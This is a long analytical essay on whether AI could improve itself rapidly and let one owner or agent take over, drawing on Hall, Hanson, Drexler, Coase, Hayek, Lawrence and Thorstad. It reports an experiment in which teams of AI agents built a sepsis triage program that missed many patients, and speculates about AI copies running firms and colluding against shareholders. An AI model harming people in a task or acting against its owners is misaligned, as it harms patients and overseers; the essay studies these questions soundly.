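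Hall called this rate an upper bound under the conditions of the time and doubted that the field would reach it. Most technologies improve exponentially for a while and then level off, memory and communications may not keep up with processors, and nobody expects all of a profession's salaries to go to machines instead of people. The bound excludes an AI that goes from human level to supremacy overnight, but it still allows large leads. At this rate, a project one year ahead of its rival would be 3.3 times as capable, and one two years ahead would be 11 times as capable.

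### What the calculation depends on

One reader objected that Hall shouldn't treat an AI as one human researcher, because it would have enormous advantages over a human in memory and arithmetic. Hall's result holds even if the AI is much more productive than a human. An AI 1,000 times as productive as a human researcher would improve itself by 2 percent a year and would still do better as an accountant. On Hall's numbers, it would have to match the entire field of 30,000 researchers before improving itself alone worked as well as trading. A single brilliant AI would find that very hard, but an ordinary AI could do it immediately if there were 30,000 copies of it.

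The accountant also needs somewhere to buy upgrades. Hall argued that improvements in programming quickly become tools that anyone can use. He reasoned in 2009 that if automatic programming were easy for AI, there would already be assistants that made human programmers drastically more productive, and there weren't. Such assistants now exist, so this evidence now counts against him. But their developers do sell them to the public, as he would have expected. The danger for the accountant is that a developer might sell last year's model and keep this year's for its own research. Its customers could then buy upgrades every year without ever catching up.

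Hanson's word "autarky" tends to obscure the importance of secrecy. A company can benefit from the world's division of labour, buying chips, electricity and software from anyone and selling its products to anyone, while keeping its research methods and discoveries to itself. A single human-level AI would gain almost nothing from such secrecy, because it would discover very little on its own. The incentive for secrecy grows with the share of research that one owner controls.

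Suppose the whole field advances at Hall's growth rate of 0.6 a year when everyone shares. If one owner stops sharing but keeps using what the others publish and sell, that owner still advances at 0.6, while everyone else advances more slowly because they lose the owner's contribution.

| Owner's share of all researchers | Growth rate for everyone else | Owner's lead after ten years, as a ratio of capability |
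|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.59998 | 1.0002 |
| 10 percent | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 50 percent | 0.30 | 20 |
| 90 percent | 0.06 | about 220 |

This calculation assumes that research is proportional to the number of researchers. It also ignores diffusion, which would shrink the lead. On the other hand, the table keeps the owner's share constant, whereas a real owner could use its better AIs to increase it. An owner that kept its best methods secret would also lose the money it could have earned by selling them, which might have bought more computers.

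No employer in 2008 had anywhere near half of the world's AI researchers, and getting more meant finding people, training them and persuading them to stay. When the researchers are themselves AIs, their number depends on how many computers someone can pay to run, so a wealthy company could expand its research staff as fast as it could install machines. If one company had owned the 30,000 AIs in Hall's example, it would have been at the break-even point on its first day.

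That company would still be far from self-sufficient. Hall estimated that perhaps ten times as many people were improving computer hardware and software in general as were improving AI, and neither group includes the people who build power stations or mine copper. A company that did all the world's AI research would depend on others for almost everything physical, and its suppliers could refuse to serve it. A weaker form of Hanson's objection therefore still holds. To take over, the owner of most AI research would need something more, such as its own factories or a way to force other people to keep theirs running.

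### Drexler's AI services

Hanson's examples of autarky included the self-copying, bacteria-like factories that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had first described in the 1980s. Two decades after Hanson's essay, Drexler gave an account of AI close to Hanson's own in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He accepts that AI could improve AI very fast and that an intelligence explosion could follow, but he doubts that it would happen inside one agent.

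Drexler argues that if AI keeps advancing, it can gradually automate every human task, including the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips, devising training algorithms and building tests. AI can automate these research tasks one at a time; they are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. The technology as a whole then improves itself recursively, although no part of it needs to rewrite its own code.

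He calls the result comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, typically with limited time and resources. One of these services is developing new services, so the whole collection can eventually do anything, even if each member is narrow. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, said that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence". His favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but it only turns text in one language into text in another.

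Such a world might still contain agents that plan and act, but they would be products of the research system. Drexler sees little reason to make one that improves itself. Any method that let an agent redesign itself would be useful in ordinary development first, because an AI could help write better AI before it could plan and carry out a takeover. By the time somebody built a self-improving agent, the world would already have superhuman services of every kind, so the agent would have no special advantage. He finds it hard to imagine one system containing more AI capability than everything outside it.

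People may want open-ended agents more than Drexler suggests. Someone who wants an AI to make money without supervision or a fixed task, for example, has a use for one. Drexler himself thinks people will probably build one unless others prevent it, because so many want to. His claim about timing therefore matters more than his claim about incentives.

He cites a translation system from 2017 as evidence that specialisation comes naturally. One component of the system sent fragments of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks had the same design, but during training each came to specialise in a particular aspect of grammar or meaning. This is good evidence that division of labour helps AIs, but it is not evidence that the specialists would have different owners, because all of these networks belonged to one system.

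Drexler accepts the point about ownership. He writes that if progress became very steep and depended on tools that their owners kept private, wide gaps could open between competing groups and concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leader. His model gives reasons to doubt that a single self-contained agent would take over, but it is compatible with one company owning most of the services.

### General-purpose models and teams of agents

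Drexler's report came out just before general-purpose language models became the centre of the field. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, revisited it in a 2023 post, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. He had the impression from the report that developers would train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest. Instead, they trained one large "foundation model" on very broad data and then adapted it to many tasks at little extra cost.

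Barnett illustrates the difference with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each task separately. Automating ten tasks then costs $10 trillion, and companies will automate the economy slowly. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, automating the same ten tasks costs $1.009 trillion. Once somebody has paid for the general model, nearly everything else becomes cheap to automate. The general model is one big lump of innovation, whereas Hanson predicted many small ones. Barnett adds that generality has come in steps, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the lump may not arrive all at once.

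Hanson's essay was less accurate than Drexler's report on this point. He had expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass for human in conversation. Instead, developers built the broad module early and made the specialised tools from it. But the developer of a broad model still depends on others, because training it takes a worldwide supply of chips and a vast amount of other people's writing.

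The economics of foundation models also leave room for few suppliers. Barnett argues that training has such a high fixed cost, and customers are so unwilling to use a much weaker model, that a firm whose models lag the leader's by a factor of 100 in scale would have practically no market. Thousands of companies might then provide specialised AI services built on a handful of base models. These companies and their suppliers would depend on one another, as Hanson expects, but not equally, because a company that rents a model can perhaps switch suppliers but can't easily train a competitive model itself.

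Specialisation persists because a large general model is expensive to run. Barnett expects companies to shrink models for narrow jobs such as translation and to keep the most general ones for work like running a company. In his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler supports his view by pointing to systems in which one model directs several specialised agents, and remarks that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. These teams resemble his services, since each agent gets a limited job and returns a result. But the director and the workers can all be copies of one model with different instructions, which is much less variety than his report led readers to expect.

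A commenter on Barnett's post argued that this makes today's AI look more like Yudkowsky's single agent than like Drexler's economy. The commenter said that the copies of a model are identical, with the same memories and largely the same values, so in the sense that matters there are only a handful of AIs. Barnett replied that GPT-4 performed limited tasks on request and that its copies did not work together towards any long-term goal. He was right about GPT-4. The copies in a modern agent team do follow a common plan, but it is normally the plan of the customer using them.

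## Why one firm does not own everything, and whether the reasons hold for AI

Hanson expects AIs to depend on one another as firms do, and no firm has come close to owning the whole economy. Walmart shows how far one firm can centralise and where it stops. In 1987 it connected all its stores to headquarters through the largest private satellite network in the US at the time. By 1991 its computers were generating each store's restocking orders, and managers at headquarters chose which items each store would carry. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses Walmart as an early example of computers moving decisions to the centre. It also reports that the market share of the four largest US retailers has grown from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent today. But Walmart still buys its goods from manufacturers and still has rivals.

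The comparison with firms supports a multipolar outcome if whatever stopped Walmart from owning everything would also stop an AI, but it is much weaker evidence if firms stay small mainly because they employ humans.

### The cost of organising

The standard explanation of why firms are the size they are comes from Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase observed that using a market has costs, because people have to negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

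Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. He answered that organising work also has a cost, and that the cost of organising each extra task tends to rise as the firm grows. The person in charge makes more mistakes about where to use people and equipment, especially when the work is varied or spread over a large area. Staff may also cost more, since some people prefer working in a small business. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying the result from somebody else.

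AI should make it easier to organise work within a firm. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expects firms staffed entirely by AIs to become much larger than today's, partly because it is hard to communicate more efficiently than with an exact copy of yourself. He was only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

But AI should also make markets cheaper to use, since it can look for suppliers, draft contracts and check deliveries. In a footnote, Coase made this point about the telephone, which would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets by more than it reduced the cost of organising work within the firm. Suppose a firm can do a job itself for $10 or buy it for $8. If AI reduces these costs to $3 and $2, the firm will still buy. We can't use Coase's theory to predict whether AI will make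 firms larger until we know which cost falls further.

### Knowledge that headquarters lacks

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for doubting that anyone could run a whole economy from the centre. He argued that no planner could gather the necessary knowledge, because millions of people each hold a small part of it. One person knows that a ship is about to leave half empty, and another knows where there is spare stock. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and some of it is out of date within hours. Prices let people use it without anyone collecting it. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises and distant buyers use less, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

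Walmart's headquarters already learns from checkout data much of what only a shopkeeper used to know. AI copies could provide more, because a copy working in a shop could record whatever it noticed and pass it on. Patel imagines a central AI that keeps absorbing what its copies learn, much as Tesla can improve one driving system with records from millions of drivers.

This would weaken Hayek's objection inside the firm, but the firm's copies would still not know what outsiders kept private. A supplier with its own AI might know its true costs exactly and have good reason to hide them. The central AI would also need enough computing power to use everything its copies sent it.

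### Employees with their own aims

An owner may want profit while an employee wants an easy week or a bigger department. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. Agency costs are what the owner spends on supervision and incentives, plus what the owner still loses when employees don't act as the owner wants.

Large firms also make decisions slowly. By Patel's round figures, Google has 200,000 employees and 30,000 middle managers, or about one for every seven employees. If each manager supervises about seven people, five or six layers of managers separate an ordinary employee from the chief executive. Managers at each layer take time to pass a report up and leave something out.

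Patel imagines replacing all 30,000 managers with copies of one AI chief executive. The copies could review every product and answer every customer, and none would be pursuing its own career. If this worked, it would remove most of the delay and most of the conflict between managers and the company.

It would work only if the developers could give the AI the goal they wanted and every copy kept it. Copies that start out identical may diverge as they work. Two copies might both aim to maximise the company's profit but disagree about which of their projects should get more computers.

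Patel also expects one agency problem to get worse. The AIs running the company would know nearly everything about it, while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. The AIs might then work together well without serving the company's legal owners. That would hurt the shareholders, but it wouldn't stop the AIs from acting as one agent and taking control of other people's resources.

### A test with teams of copies

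Experiments with current AIs suggest that copies can fail to act as one agent even when none of them has a private aim. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which every member ran on the same model. In the main experiments, a manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. The researchers repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

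One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case would be fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would bring the average cost to $1,445.

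The researchers tested which goal the agents would sacrifice. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Greater capability therefore didn't reliably make teams behave more like single agents.

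Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

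Letting the agents share a group chat or review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for its safety, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams close to single agents in nearly every case, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news recommender.

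The teams had a common goal and identical members, but they still chose differently than a single copy would have if it had seen the whole job. For an owner, this is an agency cost without any conflict of interest. The teams weren't necessarily inefficient. Their program caught fewer sepsis cases but also spent less, so an owner who cared only about money might have preferred it. The problem could also be solved with one document and one appointment, which is less than human firms usually need to solve their agency problems. And because the agents could communicate only through assignments, messages and shared files, the experiment doesn't test the merged minds that Patel describes. The results are good evidence that copies have trouble coordinating, but not that this would stop a firm of AIs from growing.

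### What antitrust law could do

Governments can also stop a firm from growing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that merger control and forced break-ups can prevent centralisation even where it would be efficient. Rules that let customers take their data to a competitor can help smaller firms enter a market.

These laws would still apply to a company that copies its AIs, but copying may make them less effective. Merger control works best against a firm that grows by buying its rivals. A firm of AIs could grow by renting more computers and running more copies, which would leave regulators no merger to block. Court cases are also slow. If one took five years and the firm's capability doubled every year, the firm would be 32 times as capable at the end of the case as at the start. The law would still restrain the firm as long as the government was willing and able to enforce a judgment.

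### Specialists with one owner

The gains from specialisation that Hanson describes don't depend on the specialists having separate owners. Some economists had claimed that firms exist because something must coordinate the division of labour. Coase replied that prices already do this, so economists needed to explain why a manager sometimes does it instead.

Managers coordinate much of the work in an economy. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green, because almost everyone works inside an organisation. For example, Walmart's drivers don't sell their services to its cashiers, although each depends on the other's work.

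An AI company could train some copies of its AI in chip design and others in contract law, then assign each copy its tasks. It could also set internal prices and let the copies bid for computing time. Either way, the company would gain from specialisation and keep all the proceeds. Comparative advantage is a reason to divide work between a strong AI and a weak one, but it applies just as well when both have the same owner.

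### When central ownership is more efficient

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model mathematically how AI might change where control is best held. In the simplest version, a company headquarters deals with two local managers, who might each run a café. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to invest, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to how much each adds to the groups that could form among them.

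A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to invest, because she can still earn something from it if talks with headquarters fail. If headquarters owns both cafés, it has a stronger reason to invest itself, and it can run them to fit together. Two numbers describe this trade-off:

- λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1, joint direction adds nothing.
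- α is the fraction of the value of that effort that the manager could obtain without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, for example, joint direction must make the managers' effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership can still be better when the condition fails, particularly if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers' effort.

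Hayek's argument is about local knowledge. Suppose a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has and can't pass on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the café, so the manager should own it. If AI can record what she knows, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café, and the condition above applies again.

AI also increases the amount of information that headquarters can process. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle only K, the condition becomes

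λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle 10 of them, about 2.4 if it can handle 50, and about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. An AI with enough computing power could therefore make central ownership worthwhile even when coordination brings only a modest gain.

The gain has to exist, however. Cafés in one chain can share suppliers and recipes, but a café and a copper mine have little to coordinate, so λ for that pair would be close to 1. The model gives a good reason to expect larger firms in industries whose parts depend heavily on each other, but much less reason to expect one firm to own every industry. It also assumes that the parties choose an arrangement cooperatively, so it doesn't explain how a firm would take assets from owners who refused to sell.

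AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. If a small café can rent an AI with the same knowledge as a chain's headquarters, the café has less need to join the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but think the centre will keep its advantage where λ is high and α is low. They predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, but not a single owner. Their evidence comes mostly from older information technology, and they acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

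Some decisions must be made locally because signals take time to travel. A spacecraft on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth every time there is a rock in its way. But it still belongs to the space agency that sent it, so the need for local decisions is only weak evidence that there will be separate owners.

### Planning without competitors

Branwen asks why the best-run companies don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Companies differ, and competition eliminates some of them, but a successful company can't copy itself accurately. When it starts a new division, it may get something quite unlike the original. AI might also remove this weakness, because a company made of software could copy its best team exactly, and then do it again in the next industry.

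Branwen also gives a reason why such a company might still need competitors. Managers can plan faster and more cleverly than a market can, but their plans may rest on a mistake that nobody inside the company notices. Losses eventually expose it. Bankruptcy is a crude signal, since it shows only that something was wrong among perhaps billions of decisions, but a company can't argue its way out of it. A firm that owned everything would have no competitors to expose its mistakes in this way. Patel relies on this argument when he says that a single "gigafirm" is not inevitable.

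A firm could hold contests among its departments and give more computers to those with the best results. If the departments all ran on copies of one AI, however, they would probably share its blind spots, and a contest might never reveal the resulting mistakes. The firm could train several different AIs to avoid this, but it would then lose some of the easy communication and common purpose that made copies attractive.

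Intelligent rivals would also make the firm's planning harder. An AI might predict the demand for milk very well, because people who buy milk aren't trying to surprise it. A rival AI would try to surprise it, and could change its plans whenever it suspected that somebody had guessed them. Better AI on every side could therefore leave each planner as uncertain as before. This uncertainty protects the rivals only while they are roughly as capable as the leader.

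Physical resources remain an obstacle even if software can be copied for almost nothing. A company could put a copy of its AI in charge of every mine it owned, so distance would matter less than it did for the firms Coase described. But it would first have to acquire the mines, and as it bought more, the remaining owners could ask for higher prices, like the last householder on the route of a new railway.

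### Hanson's comparison with cities

Cities also grow through feedback, and none has absorbed the whole economy. Hanson's blog post *Is The City-ularity Near?* puts the value of the land around New York in 2002 at $5.5 trillion, or by his figures roughly a quarter of the value of all land in the developed countries. People pay so much to be there mainly because other people are there. Each improvement makes the city more attractive, which increases the reward for making the next one.

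Hanson parodies the argument for an intelligence explosion with a story about cities. Some very clever people discover a deep theory of cities and use it to design a far better city. Everybody moves in, and the designers spend the resulting trillions on an even better theory and then on a war machine, which they use to enslave everyone else. Nobody worries about this happening, because cities work well when people get thousands of details right, and no one understands enough of those details to redesign everything at once. Hanson thinks minds also have so many interdependent parts that they improve best by gradual steps.

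The comparison with cities is persuasive against a sudden leap from one brilliant design, but less so against a company that makes thousands of small improvements and keeps them all. A developer can test a change on one copy of an AI, then either discard it or install it in every other copy the same day. A city has to keep using its old streets while it tries out new ones, and a person who moves to New York has to leave somewhere else. Even if Hanson is right that AI will improve gradually, one owner could still accumulate the improvements.

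## The comparison of unlimited self-improvement with perpetual motion

Hanson uses a story about cities to question how quickly an AI could improve. A broader objection is that no machine can keep improving itself for ever, just as no machine can run for ever without fuel. If this objection succeeded, we could dismiss a runaway AI without knowing anything about firms, trade or secrecy.

Writers who compare self-improvement with perpetual motion make three different claims. Some appeal to physics and say that a machine can't give out more than it takes in. Others say that a closed system can't learn new facts about the world just by examining itself. Still others argue from experience, since early programs that tried to improve themselves soon got stuck.

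### Energy and information

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) includes the claim about physics in a long list of possible obstacles. The argument is that if intelligence is a resource like time or memory, a system can't produce more of it, because that would break the law that energy is neither created nor destroyed. But physics has no conservation law for intelligence. A teacher doesn't lose knowledge when her pupils learn, and some of them end up knowing more than she does.

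The claim about information is partly right. An AI in a sealed room can't work out yesterday's copper price, however clever it is. Yampolskiy also reports Matt Mahoney's mathematical version of the claim, which uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Suppose a program with no outside input writes an improved version of itself, which writes another, and so on. To specify version n, you need only the original program and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. A million rewrites therefore add only about 20 bits to the program's complexity.

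This limits how much the program can contain that wasn't implicit in the original, but not how useful it can be. A page of random letters has a higher algorithmic complexity than a page of clear instructions for building a radio.

### The bootstrap fallacy

AI researchers came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy" after decades of disappointment. One of the best-known failures began with AM, a program that Doug Lenat built in 1976 to explore mathematics. AM followed rules of thumb about which topics to study, which experiments to try and which results were interesting. It started well and then stalled. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, thought it stalled mainly because it couldn't find powerful new rules for the new areas of mathematics it reached.

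The obvious remedy was to have the program explore rules of thumb as well. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, did this, but it stalled too. Looking back on the excitement about AM, Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

Hall took this record seriously but thought it came from systems too simple to be a fair test. He offered two comparisons from biology. Living cells copy themselves, but no factory can build a complete copy of itself, so someone who had seen only factories might conclude that self-copying machines are impossible. Evolution, like AM, searches for new designs and builds on what it finds. If every such process got stuck the way AM did, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life.

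His most persuasive example was still the scientific community. Evolution and science both show that a system can keep improving for a very long time. They are weaker evidence that a single AI could improve itself quickly, because evolution took billions of years and science takes a large community.

### Lawrence's comparison and Landauer's principle

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at Cambridge, revived the comparison in a blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025). He imagines the car industry of 1925 with every manufacturer investing in the promise of a car that needs no fuel, and wonders whether the billions now going into superintelligence are the modern equivalent. A footnote clarifies that he is comparing perpetual motion specifically to investment in a "superintelligence singularity". He has no doubt that AI will change the world as much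 as the car did. Someone could accept the footnote's comparison and reject unlimited growth, but still expect AIs far more capable than people.

Lawrence takes his inspiration from a puzzle in physics. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon guarding a door between two boxes of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one box heats up and the other cools without anyone doing any work. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this. One solution is to count the work the demon itself must do. It has to record what it sees, and because its memory is finite, it must eventually erase old records to make room for new ones.

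Landauer's principle puts a minimum price on the wiping. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers its entropy, a measure of uncertainty about its state, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this means that they absorb at least this much heat:

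Q = kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, Q is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit.

That is a very small amount of energy. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), ranked Colossus 2 first among operating data centres, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. That power, 946 million joules a second, could erase at most about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules each.

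Lawrence's talk *Information, Energy and Intelligence* (2026) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit, a data centre running at the limit could match the operations of between 300 billion and 300 trillion brains. Even the lower figure is about forty times the number of people alive, though real chips come nowhere near the limit and counting operations is a crude way to measure intelligence.

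Brains also use far more energy than the limit requires. By Lawrence's figures, a year of brain-scale computing at the lower rate needs at least 100 joules, while an actual brain uses about 600 million. The principle applies only when a computer erases information. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, which takes up the perpetual-motion comparison, notes that reversible computing could reduce the heat further by avoiding erasure.

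### What the inaccessible game derives

Lawrence wants an equivalent of the second law of thermodynamics for intelligence, and his papers are a first step towards one. *The Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025) describes an abstract system that no outside observer can learn anything about. The system's variables can become more or less correlated, but their individual uncertainties always add up to the same total.

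A pair of coins shows how this works. Suppose the coins always land the same way up. Each coin by itself has one bit of uncertainty, so the total is two bits. The pair together has only one bit, because once you have seen one coin you know the other, and the remaining bit is their correlation. If the coins become independent, the pair has two bits of uncertainty and no correlation. In Lawrence's notation,

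I + H = C,

where I is the correlation, H is the uncertainty of the whole system and C is the fixed total.

Lawrence also assumes that H increases as fast as this rule allows. From these assumptions he derives equations of motion much like those of modern thermodynamics, with a reversible part and an irreversible part. He argues that, for very large systems that meet certain conditions, keeping C fixed amounts to conserving energy. In his post, he says this leads to a principle equivalent to Landauer's.

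Two later papers work on the foundations. *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2026) adopts the quantum definition of entropy because the ordinary one can't describe the fully correlated state in which the game should begin. *The No Barber Principle* (Lawrence, 2026) looks for rules that a system could follow without an outside referee. Lawrence calls its arguments informal.

None of the main results Lawrence lists in these papers is a limit on how far an AI can improve. He wrote in the original post that the work was "clearly still a long way from its destination" and probably contained some clumsy mathematical errors. The game also doesn't match what he wants to explain, because it exchanges no information with the outside world, while an AI can read, run experiments and ask people questions.

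In his March talk, he goes further than in the papers. He lists limits on intelligence among the consequences of his axioms, and says that superintelligence would violate several physical bounds: nothing can learn infinitely fast, memory is finite, computing uses energy, and no process is perfectly efficient. These limits are real, but an AI would violate them only if it were infinite or perfect in some way. By October, in the talk *Information and Intelligence*, Lawrence (2026) was raising the comparison with perpetual motion only as a question.

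The limit on learning does have practical consequences. It comes from the Cramér–Rao bound, a statistical result that limits how precise an estimate can be with a given amount of data. If you toss a fair coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads, your typical error will be about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 tosses, it will be about half a point. Being cleverer doesn't help much, because the tosses contain only so much information. An AI might therefore have to wait for a trial, as people do, to learn whether a drug works.

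### What an AI can take in and work out

A perpetual motion machine fails because it has no outside source of energy. An AI on Earth takes in electricity, new chips and new data, and nobody in this debate expects one to do without them. Hall compares a mind that writes more software for itself to a growing reptile, which takes small bites at first and huge ones later. These outside inputs answer the objection from physics. Hanson's point about dependence on suppliers remains, but a supplier who might refuse is a very different kind of obstacle from a law of nature.

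An AI can also discover things without new data. A theorem already follows from its axioms, so a proof may add almost no information in the sense used in Mahoney's bound, even though mathematicians can spend decades looking for it.

AI produced many such results in 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, so a computer can verify every step. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra, that someone had found with the AI model Fable. Tao noted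 that the counterexample was extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, though the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error.

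The automated mathematicians whose absence Haase noted in 1987 have therefore arrived. In the same blog post, Aaronson described a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its human authors credit the main ideas to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. To improve itself, an AI would need better algorithms, among other things. But these results don't show that each discovery makes the AI better at finding the next one, which is where AM and Eurisko failed.

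### Theorems about what programs can't do

Some sceptics look for an impossibility proof in logic instead of physics. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. He also cites Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that required proof that its successor was better might therefore never get it.

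These theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but they don't stop an AI from finding improvements in particular cases. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* makes this point with the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, but a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be useful. If an AI can't analyse one design, it can try another. It can also run tests, as human programmers do, although tests give less certainty than a proof.

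Yampolskiy sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, a child who can't read could never learn to. The argument counts anything a program could do after rewriting itself as something it can already do.

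He also worries that a mind may be too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand its own brain. This could make improvement slower and riskier, especially if small errors build up from one version to the next. But engineers already train better neural networks without understanding most of what happens inside them.

### Diminishing returns

A sceptic can doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen without proving it impossible. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) says that his objections don't make one physically impossible. He argues that it would need a long period of accelerating growth, which is an extraordinary thing to predict, and that defenders of the hypothesis haven't given strong enough reasons to expect such growth.

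He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on research. An AI may be better at research than people are, but it also has to work on the harder problems that remain after the easy ones are solved.

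The semiconductor figures can also support a more optimistic reading. To make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity over 43 years, research effort has to grow by about 7 percent a year. That is hard to sustain with human researchers but easier with AIs, at least until chips or electricity run short. Whether adding AIs would be enough to sustain progress depends on how steeply the difficulty of research rises, which the growth equations in this debate are meant to model.

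Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes a thousand times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only about ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating power are likely candidates for the slow part. This is a good argument against an AI becoming supreme overnight. It is a weaker argument against one AI eventually gaining control, since a project that worked ten times as fast as its rivals would still have an enormous advantage.

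He also cites tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction, where exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. How strongly this counts against the explosion theory depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

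### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a broader case in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture, so improving only the brain is like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Very clever people don't take over the world, and no individual invents much alone. Civilisation as a whole builds better tools and then uses them to build better ones. It has long improved itself this way, and he thinks progress has been roughly linear because each advance runs into new bottlenecks.

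He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when you average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that we don't live in an average of all possible worlds. He gives the example of a simple rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of another head at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

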